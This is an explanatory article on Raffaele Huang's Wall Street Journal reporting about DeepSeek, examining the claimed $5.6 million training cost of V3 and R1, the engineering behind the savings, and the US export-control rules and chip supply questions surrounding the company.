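# Raffaele Huang's reporting on DeepSeek and the debate over its computing power

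## What did Raffaele Huang report about DeepSeek, and how was its rise received?

Raffaele Huang covers Asia's technology companies for The Wall Street Journal from Singapore. In late 2024 and early 2025, Huang and several co-authors reported on DeepSeek, a small Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company whose models came close to the best American ones even though US rules kept the most advanced AI chips out of China. DeepSeek said training one of those models cost $5.6 million. On January 27, 2025, as investors considered what that might mean, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. People have continued to argue about how much computing power DeepSeek really used and whether the US rules were working.

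Huang knew the chip trade before DeepSeek became famous. The National Press Foundation describes Huang's earlier work as mainly corporate news in Beijing, on cars and technology. In January 2025 the foundation gave its 2024 Hinrich award for trade reporting to a Journal series by Liza Lin, Huang and Stu Woo on China's replacement of American technology. Part of the series concerned an underground network that brought Nvidia chips into China, according to Roush's *WSJ wins NPF award for trade reporting* (2025). According to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024), the Journal found that more than 70 distributors openly advertised what they said were Nvidia products, and some sold entire servers, each with eight high-end chips, for around $300,000. The quantities were too small for a technology giant but could meet a start-up's needs. Wallace House's *China's Chip Evasions* lists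 another set of stories, by Huang and Tracy Qu, as a 2025 finalist in international reporting.

### DeepSeek and its parent company

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a primary school teacher's son from Guangdong province who studied information and electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, according to McCarthy's CNN report, *China celebrates DeepSeek's breakout AI success as tech race heats up*. In 2015 Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which picks trades with mathematical models instead of human analysts. The University of Technology Sydney's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* calls High-Flyer the first Chinese quantitative fund to raise more than 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion. The total later fell to around $8 billion.

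High-Flyer needed chips for the AI it used in trading. Liang began accumulating thousands of them from Nvidia as early as 2021, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, which describes DeepSeek as a side project at first. Fortune (2025) puts more weight on regulation, reporting that Chinese crackdowns had hurt quantitative traders and that High-Flyer turned towards a field the government favoured. In April 2023 the fund announced that it would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks. Fortune dates DeepSeek's creation to May 2023, but the Chinese outlet The Paper dates it to July, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The article adds that the company had taken no outside money by January 2025.

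That arrangement left Liang unusually free. Chinese state media counted just under 140 researchers and engineers at DeepSeek, and Liang described them as recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. The company avoided building apps and focused on its models, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile reprinted by Fidelity. It also let anyone download and modify those models. Liang told an interviewer that open source was more a cultural practice than a business one, and that a company would gain soft power by adopting it.

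DeepSeek builds large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text how to produce text of their own. Training and running these models takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from GPUs, chips made mostly by Nvidia. DeepSeek reports its training in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. A training run is the process of fitting one model to data, excluding the research and failed trials that come before it.

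Two DeepSeek models matter most to the story. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on December 26, 2024 (Liu, Qu and Jia, 2025, *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI*). V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that saves compute by activating only some parts of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on V3 and released on January 20, 2025, is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek passed R1's abilities on to smaller models through distillation, a method of training one model on the outputs of another.

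US export controls restrict which AI chips can be exported to China. Nvidia made the H800, a variant of its H100 chip for Chinese buyers, to comply with the 2022 version of those rules. The H800 has less interconnect bandwidth than the H100, so chips pass data to one another more slowly, which matters a lot when thousands of them train a single model.

### Three stories in the Journal

Huang's first big story on the subject, *China's AI Startups Are Gaining on U.S. Rivals* (Huang and Qu, 2024), reported in the print edition of December 27 that Chinese start-ups were catching up with the leading American models faster than many in the industry had expected. DeepSeek had released V3 a day earlier, but the story opens with a preview model from November, which DeepSeek said compared favourably with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September. Among other Chinese companies,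 Moonshot AI said that it had a mathematics model close to o1, and Alibaba said that one of its experimental models had beaten the o1 preview in mathematics.

Andrew Carr, an AI entrepreneur and former fellow at OpenAI, said in the story that DeepSeek's researchers had tried to replicate OpenAI's reasoning model and "figured it out within a few months", which surprised many of his colleagues. He did not say there what the work cost or which chips it needed, the questions that dominated the debate a month later. Huang and Qu also warned that the claims were hard to evaluate, because the companies had published no papers on these models and the field had no single agreed test. One common test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for the strongest high-school students, but a good score on it is little evidence of a model's other abilities. DeepSeek soon addressed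 the lack of papers by publishing ones on V3 and R1.

The Indian newspaper Mint carried the same text under the headline *Don't look now, but China's AI sector is catching up fast* (Huang and Qu, 2024). Its subheading attributes the start-ups' progress without leading-edge chips to "workarounds", so the idea central to the January coverage had already appeared in December.

By late January the tone had changed. The Journal's next story was "Silicon Valley Is Raving About a Made-in-China AI Model". The Wire China lists it without a reporter's name, so it is safest to credit the newspaper. According to the subheading, people called DeepSeek "amazing and impressive" although it worked with less-advanced chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used those words about R1 in a post on X. ETCentric's *Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Disrupting the U.S. Tech Sector* (2025) quotes more of the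 Journal's coverage from those days. Barrett Woodside, co-founder of the AI hardware company Positron, found DeepSeek "very cool", largely because its models were open. The Journal also compared the $5.6 million figure with the $100 million to $1 billion that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, had given as the cost of building a model. Andreessen invests in technology companies and Woodside sells hardware to run AI, so neither was a disinterested judge, but American investors and engineers are not usually so enthusiastic about a foreign competitor.

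The third story appeared on the Journal's front page on January 29, 2025, as "How China's DeepSeek Outsmarted America". Mint ran it as *How China's DeepSeek Outsmarted US*. Woo and Huang (2025) argued that a team of young engineers had used clever programming to get more out of limited hardware, and that a loophole in the American rules had let DeepSeek obtain advanced chips. The headline credits only the cleverness, so the point about the loophole is easy to miss. That point matters because DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that advanced chips are unnecessary if the company got such chips through a gap in the rules.

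The story's description of the team drew on an interview Liang gave to a Chinese publication in 2023. Liang said most technical posts went to new graduates or people with a year or two of work experience. He said experience could be an obstacle because experienced people immediately say how to do something, while inexperienced people have to explore until they find a solution that fits the circumstances. Liang was describing his own hiring, and his account cannot show that the team's youth produced the result. Schneider and colleagues point out that other Chinese AI labs look for similar recruits.

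### The market fall and Silicon Valley's verdict

Share prices fell between the second and third of these stories. For two years investors had bought technology stocks because they believed AI would raise productivity, and they had treated Nvidia's position as almost unassailable. Banerji, Fitch and Langley (2025), in *DeepSeek Flips Script on AI*, reported that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on Monday, January 27, the largest one-day loss for any public company. Bloomberg put the figure at $589 billion in a headline. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3 percent, and Woo and Huang put the losses across Wall Street at $1 trillion.

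Investors sold because American technology companies were spending enormous sums on chips and data centres, and might not need to spend so much if a small Chinese company could match their models with far less. They acted on that possibility within a day, well before anyone could have checked it. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9 percent on the Tuesday, according to Stanford FSI, but this did not make up the loss, since they had fallen by more than 10 percent and the rebound started from the lower price. The fall is good evidence of what investors feared, but a rather poor guide to DeepSeek's costs.

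People who build or finance AI were divided. RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the models "seriously impressive". Andreessen spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957, and President Donald Trump called it a wake-up call. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was less enthusiastic, remarking that copying something known to work is relatively easy, while doing something new without knowing whether it will work is hard. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but his remark is consistent with Carr's description of DeepSeek's researchers as people replicating o1.

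Others doubted the company's account of itself. Ray Wang, who heads the Silicon Valley advisory firm Constellation Research, told Fortune (2025) that the affair was "obviously a psyops", a psychological operation, and described DeepSeek's work as "reverse engineering for efficiency". He still expected AI models to need large amounts of expensive computing power. Elon Musk was among those who questioned how many chips the company had really used, according to UTS's *DeepSeek*, another article on the Sydney university's site. The sceptics argued that DeepSeek could not admit to having chips that US rules forbade. This would give the company a motive for concealment, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek concealed anything. More cautious analysts told CNN that they needed more information to verify the price.

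### Celebration in China

Chinese users treated the market fall as a national victory. McCarthy reports that more than a dozen hashtags about it trended on Weibo early that week. In one, viewed tens of millions of times, users claimed that DeepSeek had overturned US stocks overnight. In another, they claimed that Meta, the owner of Facebook and a heavy investor in AI models, was in a panic. DeepSeek's app had also overtaken ChatGPT at the top of international app store charts. Feng Ji, founder of the studio behind the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek an achievement that "shapes our national destiny", a phrase that Weibo users also used in comments.

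Some of the enthusiasm had little to do with rivalry. Schneider and colleagues describe users who admired the model's Chinese poetry, and tutorials that advised people to write short prompts and ask DeepSeek to talk like a human. One widely shared post came from a user whom the model had moved to tears. Foreign coverage focused more on how the assistant followed the Chinese government's line or declined to answer when asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre or the Hong Kong protests.

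The Chinese government had noticed Liang before the market fall. On January 20, a week before the fall and the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The state broadcaster CCTV showed the youthful-looking founder among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. The Journal reported that Liang discussed how Chinese companies could narrow the gap with the United States. The previous July, Liang had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the real gap between the two countries was between originality and imitation, and that DeepSeek's difficulty was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

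### What Chinese specialists said about compute

Chinese specialists took a more sober view than the public did. On January 26, the day before Nvidia's fall, the venture capital firm Shixiang gathered dozens of AI researchers, investors and practitioners for a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek, and the participants later released a summary. ChinaTalk translated it as saying that demand for compute remains strong and that "no company has enough". Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* gives a milder version, in which *most* companies struggle to meet their needs. The summary attributes hardly any of its points to named speakers, and the Geopolitechs version includes a notice that it does not represent the position of any particular person or institution. The summary is best read as a record of what informed people in China were willing to argue that week.

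Their main argument was that explorers need far more compute than followers. An explorer trains many models without knowing which will work, and most of that spending never shows in the finished product. A follower already knows roughly what to aim for and can get there with about a tenth of the compute. On this view, DeepSeek's low costs were real but partly due to its being a follower, and the summary states that R1 does not mean future training will be cheaper. Participants also thought it had been comparatively easy to catch up in reasoning because the design of such models had changed little. They expected short-term pressure on chip stocks but did not see DeepSeek as a threat to Nvidia, which they thought would grow for as long as AI did.

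They took DeepSeek seriously. They thought it might do even better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips, and they estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States, rather than the two years outsiders had assumed. They were most surprised by the evidence from R1 that a model might learn to reason without supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which developers train it on worked examples. But developers had not switched to DeepSeek in large numbers, because the leading closed models followed coding instructions better.

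Huang returned to the compute question a year later in *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (Huang and Qu, 2026), which reported on a January conference in Beijing where the mood was gloomy. Justin Lin, who leads development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking companies like OpenAI within three to five years at 20 percent or less. People familiar with DeepSeek's work told the reporters that the company had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers while developing its next flagship model, found the results unacceptable, and turned to Nvidia chips for some of the training. The story also cites a more encouraging estimate from the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek and Alibaba had narrowed the gap with the best American models to as little as four months, from an average of seven in recent years.

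DeepSeek released that flagship, V4, in April 2026. It could run on Huawei's processors and was again very cheap to use, though it shook markets less than its predecessor had, according to Fortune (2026). Liang met investors the following month, and a transcript of the meeting leaked in July. In the transcript, Liang named compute as the one thing that kept China's top labs from catching their American peers, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026).

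## What did the $5.6 million training cost cover?

The $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's training run. A table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this estimate and lists the GPU-hours for three stages. In pretraining, by far the longest, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Context extension trains it to handle longer passages, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions.

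| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours (H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 hourly rate is an assumed rental price, not a figure from DeepSeek's accounts. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost about $8.4 million. DeepSeek also stated that the total covers only the "official training" of V3. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The total also doesn't include salaries or the cost of collecting the data.

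The post-training figure of 5,000 hours looks remarkably low. One reason may be that DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from an early model in the R1 series, and the table has no separate entry for training that model.

### How the figure reached the press

The $5.6 million figure came from DeepSeek's own paper, which the reference list in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) dates to December 27, 2024. A month later, on the day of the market fall, Shapero and Nazzaro wrote in The Hill's *DeepSeek's rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* that DeepSeek claimed to have spent just $5.6 million to train its "latest models", and they credited The Wall Street Journal with reporting this first. The Journal did print the figure in late January and may well have brought it to a wide readership, but The Hill's credit is weak evidence that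 no other outlet had reported it earlier.

The figure's meaning had changed by the time it appeared in The Hill. The story was mainly about R1, which had come out a week earlier, so a reader would naturally take $5.6 million as the price of R1. The story also described an assumed rent for one training run as money that DeepSeek "spent". An analyst at the financial services company Morningstar told Shapero and Nazzaro that China had "found a way to not rely on the chips", although DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips.

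### Checking the GPU-hours

The number of GPU-hours fits the other details that DeepSeek published, though many people found it hard to believe. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster of 2,048 H800s. At that rate, pretraining took the 2,664,000 GPU-hours in the table, or about 54 days. DeepSeek's engineers later reported a speed of 273 billion tokens a day on the same number of chips (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*), which also works out at about 54 days.

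The amount of arithmetic gives another check. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Each active parameter needs about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustment. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining required roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This works out to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip over 2,664,000 GPU-hours. The percentages that Zhao and colleagues report imply a rated peak of about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The peak is in theory twice as high with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. So the chips needed to reach only about a third of the lower peak, or 17 percent of the higher one. The engineers measured 385 to 432 trillion operations a second. Their count is higher because it includes relating tokens to one another,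 which the rule of six leaves out.

Epoch AI did a similar calculation soon after R1's release and got 23 percent of the 8-bit peak, but it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek later described. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and its analyst was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

These checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders cannot count the tokens used to train it. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this size. Even if the true amount were double, the same method would give about $11 million, still far below the $100 million to $1 billion that the Journal compared with DeepSeek's figure.

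Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another model that anyone can download, is a better comparison because its training can also be measured in GPU-hours. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips to train a model that performed about as well as V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times V3's total and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Nearly all of the gap comes from the amount of computation per token, which Zhao and colleagues put at 2,448 billion operations for Llama and 250 billion for V3.

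Llama is a fairly easy model to beat on this measure, since it uses all its parameters for every token. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. They also cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year, and they point out that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model people often compared with V3, had come out in May 2024. On that view, V3 was a very good result at a time when the compute needed was already falling steeply, though they credit DeepSeek with reaching that combination of cost and ability first.

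### Where the savings came from

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about an eighteenth of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that every token passes through. For each token, the model scores every expert and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring ones.

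This works well only if tokens are spread fairly evenly across the experts. If most go to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts become overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty and relied mainly on an adjustable number added to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts receive a token but not how much their output counts, so it interferes less with what the model learns.

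Eight-bit arithmetic saved more. Eight-bit numbers take up half the memory of 16-bit ones and in theory double the speed, but they cover a narrow range. Software has to scale values to fit that range, and one unusually large value can ruin the precision of every value scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled values in small groups, so that an outlier could affect only its own group. The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek got around this by regularly moving the running totals to a more precise part of the chip.

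DeepSeek first tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens, and found that their error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit arithmetic. The $5.6 million excludes these trials. The larger model resembled V3's predecessor, V2, which needs about 60 percent as many operations per token as V3. At V3's cost per operation, one trial of that model would cost roughly $220,000, and DeepSeek also needed a 16-bit run for comparison. The method was new for an openly released model of V3's size, but Patel and colleagues write that leading American labs had used 8-bit training for some time.

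Communication was a harder problem, partly because of the H800's slower links. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to the chips holding their experts and back. Epoch AI estimated that, if all this traffic used the network between servers, just delivering tokens to their experts during the forward passes through the model would take more than 11 days. With the return trips and the passes used to adjust the parameters, communication alone could easily take longer than the 55-day run.

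DeepSeek reduced communication delays in two ways. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work so that a chip computes one piece while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek had found that communication would otherwise take about as long as computation, so overlapping the two saved a great deal of time. The company also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server, then moves between chips over links inside the server, which are about three times as fast.

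V3 also saves money by compressing its attention memory, though mostly after training. As a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it can relate new tokens to old ones. V3 compresses this information to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Zhao and colleagues. The smaller memory lets a company serve more users with the same hardware. This helps explain why DeepSeek could charge so little, but price is a poor guide to efficiency. R1 cost customers $2.20 per million tokens of output and OpenAI's o1 cost $60, and Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's willingness to sell close to cost.

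### The librarian who has not read every book

Woo and Huang explained this efficiency more simply to the Journal's readers, using a comparison from Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND, who likened DeepSeek's approach to a librarian who has not read every book. The comparison fits V3's training badly, because the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which amount to trillions of words, and Epoch AI found that quantity in line with other models of V3's scale. The mixture of experts instead saves computation by using only part of the model to process each token.

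The comparison is slightly more apt for obscure facts. On SimpleQA, an English test of such facts, V3 answered 24.9 percent of questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2 percent. But V3 did better than GPT-4o on the Chinese version, so the difference probably has more to do with which training data DeepSeek chose than with how little it used.

R1 does much of its work after someone asks a question. DeepSeek trained it largely through reinforcement learning, trial and error in which software rewards the model for correct answers. The clearest evidence comes from R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner trained only this way. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, while its answers grew longer and included more checking and second attempts. A spokesperson for Nvidia, which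 sells AI chips and so benefits from demand for compute, told The Hill that DeepSeek was a perfect example of "test time scaling", which means using more compute when answering.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the R1 paper, that R1 could not use search engines or calculators. It worked out its answers from what its base model, V3, had learned in pretraining, so its success depended on that earlier training.

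### What R1 added to the bill

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 when it released the model. It gave its first estimate in September 2025 with the Nature paper, according to CTV News. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 itself took the same chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000, again at $2 an hour.

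The $294,000 comes on top of V3's cost because DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the model as it stood before post-training, and the sum paid only for the additional stages that taught it to reason. Anyone starting without V3 would have to pay for both, about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's method of counting. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, makes this clear in the text. Its subheading, however, describes a market-shaking model made for $300,000, so the new figure, like the $5.6 million, was presented in the press as covering more than it did.

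The total was about a third of the roughly $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI had assumed that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers to each, but DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, or less than a hundredth as many answers per step. The smaller gap in cost suggests that the chips ran much less efficiently at this stage than Epoch AI had assumed.

In January, Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the figure would show that it had more chips than it had implied. The figure DeepSeek later published does not support this, since 512 chips is only a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. Like V3's figure, R1's figure leaves out preparatory work. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and its table includes only hours on H800s.

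### What DeepSeek spent altogether

Patel and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of the company's total spending. They were confident that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. They put the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They argued that quoting $6 million as the cost of V3 was like taking one item from a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the whole product.

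They were right about the headlines, though DeepSeek's paper had never presented the sum as the whole cost. Their examples of missing expenses are persuasive. They write that compressed attention alone took a team several months to develop, plus the GPU-hours involved. They also repeat a claim that DeepSeek offered promising candidates salaries of more than $1.3 million. Five such salaries would exceed the cost of V3's training run.

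Owning chips also costs far more than renting them for two months. V3's cluster had 256 servers with eight chips each. At the underground market's price of around $300,000 a server, it would cost about $77 million. DeepSeek may have paid quite different prices, but a competitor without such a cluster could have repeated the work for $5.6 million only if someone was willing to rent it one.

The SemiAnalysis totals are also uncertain, because they are outsiders' estimates that depend on how many chips DeepSeek had, which is disputed. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the hardware and used it for trading, serving customers, research and training. Only part of the $1.6 billion can therefore be counted as a cost of V3, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

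### The suspicion of distillation

OpenAI raised a different objection to the low cost. In late January 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, which would breach its terms of service, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models, as Nolan reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025). OpenAI told Chadwick (2025) of Euronews more generally that Chinese companies and others were "constantly trying to distil" the leading American models.

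If the suspicion is correct, V3's GPU-hours would be the same, but some of the model's ability would rest on work that OpenAI paid for. The $5.6 million would therefore be a poor guide to what a company would need to spend without a stronger model to learn from.

DeepSeek answered in the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's researchers also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

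Two outside researchers found this rebuttal reasonably convincing. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had reviewed the paper for Nature. He could not be completely sure that R1's training had included no OpenAI examples, but said other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method could work without them. Those attempts are evidence about the reasoning stage, which accounts for $294,000 of the bill. They are much weaker evidence about V3, where most of the money went, and DeepSeek did not publish the training data that would let anyone check.

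## Which chips did DeepSeek have, and how did it get them?

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It could lawfully buy such chips for part of 2023 because the United States' first definition of a restricted AI chip did not cover them, a loophole that Woo and Huang described in their front-page story.

### The gap in the 2022 rules

The United States announced its first broad restrictions on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and the main test for chips took effect two weeks later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence for China only if a chip's connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total and its processing performance reached 4,800. Performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip reaches 4,800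 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both conditions and needed a licence.

A chipmaker could keep selling to China by bringing just one of the two numbers below its threshold. Nvidia made the H800 by keeping the H100's computing speed and slowing its links to other chips. The H800 scores about 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold, but its links run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Most Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

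Engineers can work around slow links with software, as DeepSeek did. They have much less room to make up for missing arithmetic.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old definition with a simpler one that dropped the link test, effective November 17, 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed. Without the link test, the unchanged performance threshold of 4,800 was enough to cover the H800.

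The new rule also added a measure called performance density, a chip's performance score divided by its area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, a data-centre chip that scored only 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92. Without this threshold, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each below the limit, for customers to combine. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". A lower tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping these to China.

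Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its score of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are both just below the thresholds for the lower tier. Because the limits no longer covered link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 990 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Performance score under the rules | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
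| Links to other chips, per second | 900 gigabytes | 400 gigabytes | 900 gigabytes |
| Memory speed, per second | 3.35 terabytes | 3.35 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes |
| Allowed for China under the 2022 rules | No | Yes | Not yet on sale |
| Allowed for China under the 2023 rules | No | No | Yes, until April 2025 |

In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, though it agreed that summer to let sales resume.

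### Was the opening a year long, and was the next chip much weaker?

Woo and Huang wrote that the opening lasted "about a year". The rules did leave a gap from October 2022 to the autumn of 2023, but the H800 was openly on sale for only about seven months of that time. Nvidia first filled the gap with the A800, a slowed version of the A100, and confirmed only in March 2023 that it was selling the H800 in China. In late October the US government told Nvidia to apply the new licence requirement immediately instead of on November 17. DeepSeek did not exist until May or July 2023, so either it bought its H800s in its first few months or High-Flyer bought them.

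The story also described the successor chip, the H20, as significantly weaker, which is true for training. Each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations a second during V3's pretraining, by the calculation from parameters and tokens, which is more than the H20's peak of 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If H20s had reached the same fraction of their peak speed as the H800s did, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 of them to finish in the same two months.

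When a chip runs a finished model, it has to read the model's active parameters from memory to write each token, and it performs only about two operations with each one. An H100 could do nearly 600 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and an H20 about 74, so either chip spends most of its time waiting for memory when it serves a single user. The H20 is better at serving a single user because its memory is about a fifth faster. This advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With enough users, the H100 is the better chip because it does arithmetic faster.

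That distinction matters more for R1 than for V3, because R1 generates long answers both in training and in use. The H20 was a poor substitute for the H800 for training V3's successor, but it was fairly good for serving R1 to the public.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The best evidence is for the 2,048 H800s. That number comes from DeepSeek itself, but it fits the other details of the training run. It is the size of one cluster, and DeepSeek never presented it as all the chips the company owned.

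There is also good evidence that DeepSeek had about 10,000 A100s. Patel and colleagues say High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before any restrictions, and the later rules did not require it to give them up. DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of that size in a 2024 paper, and DeepSeek also used A100s in preparing R1. An A100 does a little under a third as many 16-bit operations a second as an H800, so 10,000 of them could do roughly as many as 3,000 H800s.

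The larger totals are much less certain. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, made up of around 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely, but it did not publish evidence that would let an outsider check these numbers. The mix also matters legally. DeepSeek could have bought the H800s and H20s lawfully while they were on sale, but the export rules covered the H100 from the start, so any H100s in China had probably got there in breach of them.

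Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had, as he understood it, about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. He offered no evidence, and Scale worked for DeepSeek's American competitors. His number matches SemiAnalysis's total for all Hopper chips, so he may have heard a similar estimate and taken it to mean H100s alone. Patel and colleagues specifically warned against that confusion. It would be a large error, since 30,000 H20s can do only about as much arithmetic as 4,500 H100s.

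Nvidia sided with DeepSeek, describing its computing power as "fully export control compliant" in the same statement that praised it as an example of test-time scaling. In June 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia knows more than most about where its chips go, but it sells many of them through other companies and had a strong interest in showing that its sales to China were lawful. Its statements support DeepSeek's account of V3 but are weaker evidence about chips that DeepSeek might have obtained from someone else.

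Woo and Huang reported such doubts, including suggestions that DeepSeek had a larger stockpile of chips than it had disclosed or had used computing power outside China. Either would mean that DeepSeek had more compute than the V3 paper suggests, but not necessarily that it had broken the law. A company could stockpile chips while they were on sale, and a Chinese company could generally rent time on machines in another country because the rules governed the shipment of chips.

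### Blackwell chips and reports of smuggling

Huang's next big story on the chip trade was about Blackwell, the generation that followed Hopper. The Wall Street Journal published it on March 2, 2025, and Mint reprinted it two days later. In *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia's newest AI chips, defying U.S. curbs*, Huang and Lin (2025) reported that traders in China were selling computing systems with the new chips, although the United States did not allow their export there. They added that Chinese buyers might not get enough of the chips to build a world-leading AI system.

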